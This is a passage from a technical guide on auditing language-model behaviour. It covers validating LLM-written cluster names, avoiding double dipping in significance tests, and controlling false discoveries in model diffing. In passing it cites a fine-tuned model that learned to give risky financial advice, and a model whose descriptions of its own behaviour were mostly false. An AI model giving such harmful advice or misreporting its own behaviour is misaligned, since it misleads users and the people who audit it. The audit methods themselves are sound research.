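Another weakness is that the model is usually given one cluster at a time, so it can't check whether the name also fits other clusters. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) reject duplicate names, and names whose embeddings are closer to another cluster's description than to their own cluster's, and have the model write replacements. A prompt in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) instead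 presents 64 clusters together and requires contrasting names. That should reduce overlap, but it may also lead the model to exaggerate small differences. The prompt also gives the most weight to prototypical examples, so the names may still describe only the middle of each cluster.

### Naming random bundles

A simple control is to ask the same model to name randomly drawn bundles of items. The bundles should have the same size and format as the samples from real clusters, and the prompt should allow the answer "no common theme". If the model names 48 of 50 real clusters and 45 of 50 random bundles, a name is almost no evidence that a cluster's members belong together. If it names only 4 of the random bundles, the names are worth testing further.

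Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, ran this control on 38,639 Twitter biographies of people who had mentioned Donald Trump. They made ten clusters with each of three methods, plus ten random groups. For most of the groups, 39 reviewers saw the ten most common words and 20 random biographies. The reviewers could write "None" if they found no suitable name, and they did so more often for the random groups than for clusters based on a language model's embeddings. ChatGPT did the same task 39 times and could also answer "None", but never did.

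ChatGPT's names for the random groups included "Mixed Political Sentiments" and "Diverse Personal Interests and Politics". These names are loosely accurate, but they would fit nearly any sample from such a political dataset. ChatGPT also gave the random groups names more similar to each other than the reviewers did, which Miller and Alexander take as a sign that it was less prone to seeing patterns in noise. Its main failing was not saying when a group had nothing distinctive. An auditor can treat words like "mixed", "diverse" and "varied" in a name as a warning that the cluster may have nothing distinctive either.

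A naming model that looks for content can also make a formatting artifact sound like a behavior. The members of one real cluster had heavy emoji use in common, but ChatGPT called them "Polarized Political Users". Counting words helps here and doesn't require a naming model. Each cluster based on the language model's embeddings had at least 129 words that were unusually common compared with the whole dataset, while the random groups had almost none.

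Later models have also invented patterns, at least in numbers. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked five models to explain the regularity in series of five numbers. When given 100 random series, the models called them random only 12.8% of the time on average. When the prompt told them they could give that answer, the average rose to 75.8%, from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 93% for o4-mini. When OpenAI's o3 later judged its own 100 answers, it accepted only 52, so a separate checking step can catch some invented patterns.

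Number series are very different from transcripts, and these models date from early 2025, so an auditor should measure the rate for whichever model writes the names. Causal names need particular care. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models tended to treat unrelated events as cause and effect when they happened close together in time, as many events in an agent's transcript do.

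Random bundles are still an easy baseline. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that scored highest along various directions in the activations of BERT, the 2018 language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, summarizes how often annotators found a pattern:

| What the annotators read | Sets | Share with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for one of the model's own coordinates | 25 | 80% |
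| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Compared with random sentences, the model's coordinates look very meaningful. Compared with random directions, they don't stand out at all. Taking the top sentences along almost any direction selects sentences that resemble each other, and annotators find something to say about them. (Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others.)

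The equivalent control for clusters is to pick an item at random, collect its nearest neighbors and have the model name that set. If the model names such sets as readily as the discovered clusters, the auditor can't use ease of naming as evidence that the clusters are real. This result isn't evidence against the clusters either, since a random item's neighbors may all come from one real group.

### Spotting the intruder

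In an intruder test, a judge reads several members of a cluster and one item from elsewhere, and has to pick out the item that doesn't belong. Majer and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 four members and one intruder, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They varied where both came from:

| | Intruder from a random cluster | Intruder from the closest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Members near the center | 94.6% | 94.3% |
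| Members drawn at random | 77.4% | 72.4% |

Drawing the members at random lowered the score by 17 to 22 points, while using a closer intruder lowered it by at most 5 points. If the judge guesses at random whenever it can't tell which item is the intruder, a score of 72.4% means it could tell in about two thirds of the trials, since $(0.724 - 0.2)/0.8 \approx 0.66$. A score of 94.6% means it could tell in about 93% of them.

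Majer and colleagues chose each cluster's category from its five most central sentences, so the scores in the top row describe the part of the cluster that the category came from. The bottom row is more relevant to a claim about all the members, and 72.4% is still a good result. For a stricter test, an auditor can draw only members far from the center, such as the farthest quarter. Each cluster also needs its own score. In 20 trials on one cluster, a judge who is guessing gets 9 or more right only about 1% of the time.

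The judge's mistakes are worth reading because they can reveal problems with a cluster. In one trial the judge was simply wrong, but in another its choice showed that the cluster mixed opposite opinions about the same subject. That cluster was about lists of books to read before you die, and the intruder was a sentence from a reader who had loved the book. The judge instead picked a member that wondered why the book was on such lists, which was the only negative sentence of the four.

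Miller and Alexander decided against intruder tests because a biography that mentions both politics and family can belong in several clusters. A low score may therefore mean that the clusters overlap. A high score doesn't support the cluster's name, because the judge never sees the name. The Java cluster would score very high, since a Python log is easy to spot among Java logs.

### Sorting unseen items by the name alone

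To test the name itself, the auditor gives it to a second judge, together with members and outsiders that the naming model never saw. The judge doesn't know which are which and decides whether each item fits the name. There are two results to report: the share of members that the name misses and the share of outsiders that it fits. Here are made-up results for three names for the Java cluster, which has 60 members out of 1,000 transcripts:

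| Name | Members it fits | Outsiders it fits | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs into an error | 59 of 60 | 705 of 940 | 29% | 62% |
| Stops early after slow tests | 20 of 60 | 19 of 940 | 94% | 66% |
| Works on a Java project | 58 of 60 | 9 of 940 | 99% | 98% |

The second name scores very well on ordinary accuracy even though it misses two thirds of the cluster. A judge that always answered "no" would also score 94%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on members and on outsiders, gives 50% to a judge that always answers "no" or always "yes". The same problem can arise in small tests. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that extract features from language models, tests each feature on four passages that activate it and ten random ones. If none of the ten activates it, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time.

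A small cluster's name must fit only a very small share of outsiders. If a name fits all 60 members of a cluster and 5% of the 940 transcripts outside it, then 47 outsiders fit, and they make up 44% of all the transcripts that fit the name. To save reading, the judge can sort a sample of members and a sample of outsiders, but the auditor then has to scale the results up to the real group sizes. Some outsiders should come from neighboring clusters, where a vague name is most likely to fit.

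*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded version. Annotators read seven documents and 15 keywords from a cluster, write a name for it, and then rate seven more documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the name. The second seven range evenly from the cluster's best fits to its worst, and always include one with almost no connection to it. A cluster is good if its own ranking of the documents agrees with the annotators' ratings.

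The best language model judges were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator, so using a model as the judge is reasonable. But matching a human is weak evidence that a judge is right when humans disagree with each other. Agreement between the annotators was 0.55 to 0.71 for Wikipedia articles and only 0.31 to 0.37 for summaries of congressional bills, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

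The format of the test items can reveal the answer. One way to score a feature's name is to show a judge passages with certain words marked and ask whether the marks are in the right places. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined such tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Every real example was 17 tokens long, and the feature responded most strongly to the ninth. A rule that only checked whether the ninth token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9% without using the name, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read it.

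In an audit, members and outsiders might differ in length or in how the software cut them, which would have the same effect. A good control is to shuffle the names so that the judge sorts each cluster's items using another cluster's name, which should bring the score down to chance. When the same paper removed the giveaway, predictions based on the real explanations correlated with the features' activity at 0.331, compared with 0.013 for shuffled explanations. So the explanations did contain information, but the original scores measured it poorly.

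In *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, Miller and Alexander (2025) gave Gemini Pro all the cluster names at once and had it choose one for each Twitter biography. They tested 1,000 biographies for each number of clusters from 2 to 50, in seven datasets. Accuracy fell as the number of clusters rose, which is partly inevitable with more names to choose from. It also depended on how much closer a biography's embedding was to the right name than to the closest wrong name. Gemini was right about half the time when this difference in cosine similarity was 0.1, and about three quarters of the time when it was 0.2.

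Miller and Alexander recommend 16 to 22 clusters after comparing the results with random groups. But agreement for the random groups, adjusted for chance, rose with the number of clusters and eventually matched that of the real ones. It should have stayed near zero, because a random group's name can't identify members that the naming model hasn't seen. Miller and Alexander suspect that a few outliers raised the score. Biographies that appeared in both the naming and the sorting could also have contributed a little, which is a good reason to keep the two sets separate.

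Even a name that passes all these tests may not describe anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from randomly initialized models can also get names with respectable scores.

### When a fitting name supports a false claim

Auditors often cluster a model's errors and read each cluster's name as a description of where the model does badly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who do this reach correct conclusions. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs, most of which showed an object that an image classifier had failed to detect. Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, produced 40 of the groups, and another 20 were random selections of errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph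 they thought the classifier did worse on.

The researchers then looked for more photographs that matched each description and calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on all photos of the object} - \text{accuracy on photos that fit the description}.$$

They counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to test, and 51% of those were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino was significantly better than the random errors.

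Descriptions of coherent groups were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Those that matched at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The students also often disagreed about a group. Three students saw each one, and they all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups and three different descriptions for 30%.

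Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms cause the problem by looking for errors. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of all photographs of trains, and also 30% of the 200 that show trains in snow. The algorithm then has 60 misses in snow, more than enough to fill a group of 20. Every photograph in the group fits the name "trains in snow", but the classifier misses trains in snow no more often than trains in general. Someone who reads only the group can't tell, because it leaves out the 140 snowy photographs that the classifier got right.

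An audit that clusters only failed transcripts has the same problem. If a cluster's name is "fails when build logs are long", the auditor also has to find the successful runs with long build logs. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that show users this kind of counterevidence.

Later work has made the search easier. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that turns a written description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every item in the dataset. In the paper's main example, a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags comments about Muslims. A search for "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss relevant comments that mention only Turkey or Saudi Arabia, but a language model can include them. The developer can then measure the filter's accuracy on all the matching comments, not just on the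 errors that prompted the suspicion.

The language model's mistakes usually make the gap look smaller than it is. If only 80% of the items the model returns fit the description and the rest are typical of the whole dataset, a true gap of 25 points will look like 20. Checking a sample of the model's answers by hand shows how large this effect is. Readers often disagree about what a group has in common, so it also makes sense to collect several descriptions and test them all. The description with the largest gap then needs another test on new data, because the best of several results is likely to be partly luck.

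## Testing described behaviors on fresh data

Once a cluster has a name that fits, an auditor usually wants to show that its members really differ from the other transcripts. A standard statistical test comparing the two groups can't show this if it uses the same data that produced the groups. Statisticians call this mistake double dipping.

### Why the obvious test nearly always succeeds

Take 200 draws from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and cut them at their mean. The upper half averages about 0.80 and the lower half about −0.80, and the standard deviation within each half is about 0.60. A t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

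$$t = \frac{1.60}{0.60\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}}} \approx 19 .$$

The t-test assumes that nobody looked at the values when forming the groups. Here the groups were based on the values, so a difference between them was certain. This is why $t$ reached 19, when a value above 2 normally counts as significant, even though all the draws came from a single group. With 2,000 draws, $t$ would be about 59.

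Biologists often cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. According to *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022), the tutorials for two popular packages, Seurat and Monocle3, use variants of this procedure. An auditor does the same when they cluster transcripts by their embeddings, which reflect length and tone, and then report that the clusters differ significantly in length or tone.

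Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 points, each drawn from one two-dimensional bell curve. They made three clusters in each dataset with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, and tested whether the averages of a random pair differed. A valid test would give $p$ below 0.05 in about 5% of the datasets, but the ordinary test gave far too many small $p$-values.

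They also show, less obviously, that splitting the data doesn't fix the test. They clustered half of the points, assigned each point in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbors, and tested only the second half, but the $p$-values were still much too small.

The bell curve shows why. Suppose an auditor uses 100 draws to find the cut, which lands near 0, and then puts 100 new draws into the upper or lower group according to their side of the cut. The new draws had no influence on the cut, but their values still decide which group they join. The averages are again about 0.80 and −0.80, and $t$ is about 13. It is lower than 19 only because there are half as many points. (Assigning new items by distance is still fine for measuring whether two clusterings agree, as prediction strength does.)

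### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues correct the test by calculating how often a difference this large would occur only among datasets in which the algorithm returns the same two clusters. This approach is called selective inference because it accounts for how the analyst selected the question.

To calculate the $p$-value, imagine sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centers while everything else stays fixed. Let $d$ be the observed distance between the centers, $\phi$ the distance after sliding, and $S$ the set of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. Then

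$$p = \Pr(\phi \ge d \mid \phi \in S) ,$$

where $\phi$ follows the distribution it would have if the groups had equal true averages and someone had fixed them in advance.

For the 200 draws, $d$ is about 1.60. If the groups had been fixed in advance, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.14, so 1.60 would be 11 standard deviations from zero and $p$ would be about $10^{-29}$. But in a typical sample, moving the halves together by just over 0.01 pushes a point across the cut and changes the clusters, so $S$ starts just below 1.60. Given that the distance is in $S$, a value of 1.60 or more is not unusual, and $p$ is about 0.4.

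The method also worked on real cell data. Gao and colleagues split 600 memory T cells, which have no known distinct groups, into three clusters. The ordinary test gave $p$ below $10^{-307}$ for every pair of clusters, while their test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When the data contained three different cell types, their test gave $p$-values below $10^{-27}$ for every pair.

The selective test has less power. In measurements of 107 penguins, three pairs of clusters contained different species and looked clearly different on a plot, but their selective $p$-values were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. In these cases the observed distance was close to the lower end of $S$, so the algorithm's selection of those clusters already accounted for most of the evidence that they differed.

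The method also assumes that the items are independent and have bell-shaped noise of known variance. An auditor can overestimate the variance to be safe, but this further reduces power. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the method to k-means. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2026) recovered much of the power in simulations by making the merges slightly random. Its test does not need a known variance but still assumes bell-shaped noise, which is doubtful for text embeddings.

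Even a valid, small selective $p$-value does not show that a gap separates two clusters. The test compares the true averages of two groups, and its model lets every item have its own true position. If transcripts vary along a continuum, the upper half has a higher true average than the lower half, so a small $p$ would be correct even without a gap between them.

### Data thinning and synthetic null data

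Another approach splits each measurement instead of the set of items. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) gives methods for dividing a number into two independent parts that add up to the original. Suppose a transcript contains 10 error messages. The analyst tosses a coin for each one, and perhaps 6 go into the first part and 4 into the second. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two parts are independent, so the analyst can cluster on the first and test on the second.

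For a bell-shaped measurement $x$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the first part is a random draw with mean $\epsilon x$ and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of the information that goes into it. The second part is the remainder. If the analyst uses the wrong variance $\tilde\sigma^2$, the parts have covariance

$$\epsilon(1-\epsilon)(\sigma^2 - \tilde\sigma^2) ,$$

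which is zero only when the variance is right.

*Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is a serious problem for clustering. Thinning requires the variance inside each real group, which the analyst can't estimate without already knowing the groups. Suppose two groups have averages of −3 and 3 and a variance of 1 each. The variance of all the data together is 10. Thinning with a variance of 10 and $\epsilon = 1/2$ gives the two parts of the data a correlation of −0.82 within each group. If the algorithm then wrongly splits one group into two clusters, those clusters will also differ in the second part of the data, and the test will give a false positive. Pass/fail results have a more basic problem, because a single pass or fail cannot be thinned at all.

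ClusterDE, which Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ClusterDE*, developed for gene data, uses synthetic null data instead. It has four steps:

1. Simulate data with the same averages, variances and correlations as the real data, but with only one group.
2. Cluster the real and the simulated data in the same way.
3. Score how strongly each gene differs between the clusters, separately for the real and the simulated data.
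4. Subtract the simulated score from the real score, and report the genes for which the difference is large enough.

The subtraction removes the difference that clustering would create in a single group. Song and colleagues tested this on five collections of cells, each grown from a single cell line, so no genes should have differed. Across five statistical tests, ClusterDE reported no genes in 22 of 25 cases. Seurat and two earlier corrections, one based on thinning, reported thousands. Song and colleagues attribute the failure of the earlier corrections to correlations between genes.

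An auditor could apply ClusterDE to counts of features such as retries, apologies and tool calls to see which features differ between clusters by more than clustering alone would cause.

### Putting the behavior into words first

Auditors of language models have an advantage over biologists here. They can usually collect new data cheaply, and they can express a cluster as a sentence that someone can check without using the embeddings:

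1. Write the cluster as a prediction that could turn out to be false.
2. Fix the wording, the judge's instructions, the number of new prompts and the passing threshold.
3. Collect responses to prompts that played no part in the clustering or naming.
4. Show the responses to a judge in random order, hiding which group each comes from, and compare the judge's scores between the groups.

This works only if the auditor defines the groups by something other than the behavior being tested. To check the description "stops early after slow tests", the auditor can use records of test durations to choose 100 new tasks with slow tests and 100 with fast tests. The judge sees only the end of each transcript and decides whether the agent stopped early. If the agent stopped early in 30 of the tasks with slow tests and 12 of those with fast tests, the difference would be about 3.1 standard errors, with $p$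 about 0.002.

This avoids the problem with assignment by distance because the judge's answer doesn't affect which group a transcript belongs to. If slow tests made no difference, a blinded judge would find about as many early stops in each group. That holds even if the auditor's description came from a false cluster or a guess, so the test is still valid.

An auditor can easily reintroduce the circularity by accident. Suppose the judge picks out the new transcripts that fit the whole description, and the auditor then tests whether those transcripts stop early more often than the others. They will, because the judge picked them partly for stopping early. This is the same error as cutting a bell curve in two and testing whether the halves differ, except that the transcripts are split by a written description instead of by distance.

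Some descriptions, such as "apologizes and repeats the same command", have no natural comparison group. The auditor can instead test whether the behavior's rate on new prompts exceeds a level fixed in advance, such as 5%. A positive result shows that the behavior is reasonably common, but it doesn't show that the behavior forms a distinct group. With or without a comparison group, if the auditor rewords the description after seeing the results, the new wording needs another set of prompts because the first set helped shape it.

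### Systems that compare two models

This kind of test works well for comparing two models, because the tester always knows which model wrote each response. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for differences between a model and a modified version of it.

The system groups prompts by subject and collects responses from both models. It sets aside some prompts in each group, along with all their responses. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses to the remaining prompts and writes one description of how the two models differ. A second language model reads the description and a single held-out response, without being told which model wrote the response. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response matches one model's described behavior rather than the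 other's.

The system uses a rank-based test to check whether the scores separate the two models, and corrects for the number of descriptions. It also reports the AUC, the probability that a random response from the model with the described behavior scores higher than one from the other model. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The whole process costs about 9 cents per description.

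Pope and colleagues first planted differences by instructing one copy of a model to adopt a persona. They used 36 personas, such as one with a particular interest or value, and tested each on prompts about the other 35. Nearly all the descriptions passed, with an average AUC of 0.94. In every run, at least one description described the planted persona.

On average, only 65% of the prompt groups produced a description of the persona. The other descriptions usually named related but vaguer traits, and their average AUC was still 0.90. A description can therefore pass easily without naming the difference the researchers planted.

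They then examined three real changes to models. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs:

| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 descriptions) | Prompts about people and groups (50) | Questions that invite false beliefs (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
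| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model's answers to yes-or-no personality questions had barely changed, but its longer responses often drifted toward the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts concerned Albania's capital. The model with its Harry Potter knowledge removed sometimes left factual sentences unfinished or filled them with errors, although the AUC for these differences averaged only 0.59.

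The zero in the table is encouraging because a system that invented differences would probably have found some among 135 descriptions. A more direct check is to give the system two sets of responses from the same model and confirm that almost nothing passes.

Pope and colleagues warn that a description can pass the test even if parts of it are wrong. One description said that the model trained on reasoning worked step by step, stated its limits as an AI and stressed transparency. If the judge could recognize the model from the step-by-step style alone, the description would pass even if the claim about transparency were false. An auditor who cares about transparency should test that claim separately. The system also condenses its descriptions into short themes, which readers are more likely to quote, but it doesn't test the themes.

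### Simple methods do about as well

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of finding behavioral differences between two models. In the simpler one, a language model reads both models' responses to the same prompt and lists the differences. The method then embeds and clusters those differences, and a language model describes each cluster. The more elaborate method runs the responses through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

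Clustering the differences instead of the transcripts probably removes much of the influence of topic, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

Both methods looked for differences on 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model then judged each description on 500 held-out prompts, deciding which model showed the behavior more or whether neither did. Kempf and colleagues report two numbers:

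$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where the description applies}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it picks the right model}}{\text{pairs where the description applies}} .$$

Accuracy and frequency are more informative when reported separately. After one model had learned to give risky financial advice, a description of its harmful advice had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of 500 pairs. The chance of guessing all 17 correctly is about 1 in 131,000, so this is strong evidence of a rare behavior. Averaging over all 500 pairs would have made the behavior look negligible.

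Across three comparisons of models, the simpler method and the autoencoder method had similar accuracy and frequency. The simpler method gave more general descriptions, such as "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method identified the characters that draw a table. Auditors can therefore start with the simpler method, though three comparisons are too few to show that it would always perform as well.

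Neither method found that one model had learned to assume its user was a woman, a difference the researchers already knew about. The model's responses to these prompts almost never showed this assumption. Both methods reported that the responses had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but was a side effect of the training. Testing on fresh data can show that a description is false, but it can't identify differences that the methods failed to describe.

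### Many descriptions at once

If an auditor tests 40 false descriptions and accepts any with $p$ below 0.05, two will pass on average, and the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 40 descriptions would need $p$ below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it rejects many true descriptions.

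The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead accepts a few false findings and limits their expected share of the total, the false discovery rate. With $m$ tests and a target rate $q$, the auditor sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, compares the $i$-th with $iq/m$, and finds the last one that is below its limit. That description and all those above it pass. Here is an example with eight descriptions and $q = 0.05$:

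| Rank | $p$-value | Limit | Below its limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.0125 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.01875 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.03125 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.0375 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.600 | 0.04375 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.05 | No | No |

The fourth is the last one below its limit, so the first four descriptions pass, including the second. With Bonferroni, only the first would pass, and without a correction, five would pass. The limits are set this way because, if all eight descriptions were false, about 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 of them would have $p$ below 0.025 by chance, which is 5% of the four that passed.

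The guarantee applies to the list on average, not to each entry, and the weakest finding on a list is more likely to be false than the strongest. The auditor must also count every description tested, including those that looked unpromising and were left out of the report.

### Controlling false discoveries during the search

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied what happens when a language model is used both to search for behaviors and to determine which ones are real. They define a behavior as a pattern connecting inputs with outputs, so a single striking example doesn't count. One text task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and the other was to find requests that the model answers without hedging words. Three image tasks concerned the color of cats, the share of right-handed people and the ability to mirror a pattern.

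The researchers tried five search methods that relied on a language model's judgment, with no statistical test. In the simplest, the target model described its own behavior. In the most elaborate, an investigator agent chose its queries adaptively and kept a research log. The researchers then checked each claim with 100 new queries. When a Gemini model described its own recipe lengths, only about 13% of its claims passed.

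To control false discoveries, they spent half the queries on finding behaviors and the other half on testing them. They converted each $p$-value to an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the description is false. One conversion is

$$E = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1} ,$$

with $\kappa$ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a $p$-value of 0.01 gives $E = 5$. An e-value resembles the winnings from a one-dollar bet against the assumption that the behavior is absent, where a fair bet brings in no profit on average.

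An auditor can multiply the e-values from successive batches of new queries, so three batches that each have $p = 0.01$ give a combined e-value of 125. The auditor can therefore look at the evidence after each batch and decide whether to continue. Doing the same with an ordinary $p$-value, and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05, would produce far more than 5% false positives.

The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, called eBH, reports the $k$ descriptions with the largest e-values, using the largest $k$ for which

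$$\frac{k \, E_{(k)}}{K} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} .$$

Here $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, $K$ is the maximum number of descriptions and $\alpha$ is the target rate. With $K = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a description needs an e-value of at least 100 to pass alone, but five can pass together if each has at least 20. This guarantee holds however the descriptions depend on each other, unlike the guarantee for the ordinary procedure. This is useful because descriptions of one model often overlap.

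A drawback is that the auditor has to set $K$ beforehand, and setting it too high makes the test stricter than necessary. Madras and colleagues' new method, DISCO, instead uses the number of descriptions it actually tested. This would normally be unsafe, because a searcher who sees promising results could decide when to stop adding descriptions. The main version of DISCO therefore hides the model's outputs from the component that chooses what to test next, and gives it only a low, middle or high range for the evidence behind each description. DISCO also stops testing a description once its e-value is high enough or its allotted rounds run out.

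The table shows average results per run, with a target rate of 10% for the last four methods. A true discovery is one that passed the check with new queries. The researchers estimated the false discovery rate separately, because that check can miss small but real effects.

| Method | Text: true discoveries | Text: false discovery rate | Images: true discoveries | Images: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
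| Model describes itself | 1.0 | 93% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Batch testing with $K$ fixed | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| Batch testing, no correction for number | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |

DISCO found more behaviors than the other methods that guarantee a low rate of false findings. However, batch testing with no correction for the number of descriptions did about as well, which suggests that much of the improvement over the investigator agent comes from testing in batches. The correction mattered more in a simulation with very few real behaviors, where the uncorrected method exceeded its target rate and DISCO did not. An audit for rare problems is probably closer to that simulation, because most of its candidate descriptions will be false.

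Adding eBH to the search methods did not always keep the rate below 10%, and it was 29% on the handedness task when the model had described itself. Madras and colleagues suspect that some descriptions were too vague to test properly. They also caution that a behavior may hold only for prompts written the way their system wrote them.

A clustering pipeline could replace the search methods in the first half, because eBH doesn't depend on where the descriptions came from. The auditor would then test each cluster's description on new queries in the second half.

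### How many responses a test needs

Suppose a judge reads pairs of responses, one from each model, and uses a description to say which model wrote which. The description is right on 60% of pairs, where guessing would be right on 50%. With 40 descriptions and a Bonferroni correction, the result has to be about 3.02 standard errors above chance. The standard error with $n$ pairs is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so

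$$n = \left(\frac{3.02 \times 0.5}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 230 .$$

With 230 pairs, the description would be right on about 138, which is just enough to pass, so chance variation would make it fail about half the time. An 80% chance of passing needs about 370 pairs. If the auditor had tested only this description, 68 pairs would have been enough for an even chance. With the correction, a weaker description that is right on 55% of pairs needs about 910 for an even chance. When the number of pairs is fixed, dropping doubtful descriptions before testing is often better than spreading the pairs over all 40.

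### When the judge is wrong

Random mistakes by the judge make real differences harder to detect. If the judge gives the wrong answer in 15% of cases regardless of the model, an accuracy of 60% falls to $0.5 + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.30) = 57\%$. The number of pairs needed for a 50% chance of passing rises from about 230 to 465.

A more serious problem is that a judge may be able to guess which model wrote a response, which can let a false description pass. In the comparison involving risky financial advice, the modified model's responses averaged 68 tokens and the original's averaged 496. A judge given the description "the modified model is less careful" might choose the shorter response each time and almost always be right. Correcting for many tests would not help, because every description that favored short responses would still get a very small $p$-value.

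The auditor can look for this by testing a few irrelevant descriptions on the same responses, such as "the modified model is more formal". If these pass as well, the judge is using something other than the description. Cutting the responses to equal length and removing distinctive formatting may help, unless the description is about length or formatting. Kempf and colleagues recommend checking important descriptions by hand, and counting is even better where possible. They counted tables in the text and confirmed that a newer version of Gemini used them more often, in 13.9% of responses compared with 0.7% for the older version.

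### When responses share prompts

Responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, so they carry less information than their number suggests. If an auditor collects $r$ responses to each prompt and the judge's scores for them have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of responses is the total divided by

$$1 + (r - 1)\rho .$$

For 50 prompts with 20 responses each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 150 independent ones. A test that treats all 1,000 as independent will give $p$-values that are far too small. The auditor can average the scores for each prompt and run the test on the 50 averages. Collecting one response to each of 1,000 prompts would usually be better than collecting 20 responses to each of 50.

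If the same prompt appears in both the exploration data and the test data, a description of that prompt's peculiarities will pass the test even though the responses are new. Pope and colleagues therefore kept all the responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. As with resampling, prompts that share a template or a task may need to stay together. If the claim is about how the model behaves in general, some of the test prompts should come from a source that the auditor did not use for clustering.

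## Testing whether the model uses the strategy

A group of transcripts can be separate, recurring and well named even if the model reaches its answers in a way the name doesn't describe. For example, the name "stops early after slow tests" fit its cluster, but the runs ended because the context window was full. Testing whether a model uses a cue requires changing the cue and checking whether the output changes.

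### Adding and removing the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the effect of the copyright tag by removing it and by adding it. When they edited the tag out of a horse photograph that the Fisher vector classifier had recognized, the score for "horse" fell so far that the classifier no longer recognized the horse. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly rejected "horse" for this picture, but accepted that label when they added the tag.

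Grass is common in horse photographs, but it can't explain the change on its own, because the classifier rejected the car on grass when the tag was absent. The deep neural network was another control. Its score for "horse" barely changed when the tag was removed, so the edit probably hadn't damaged the picture in some general way.

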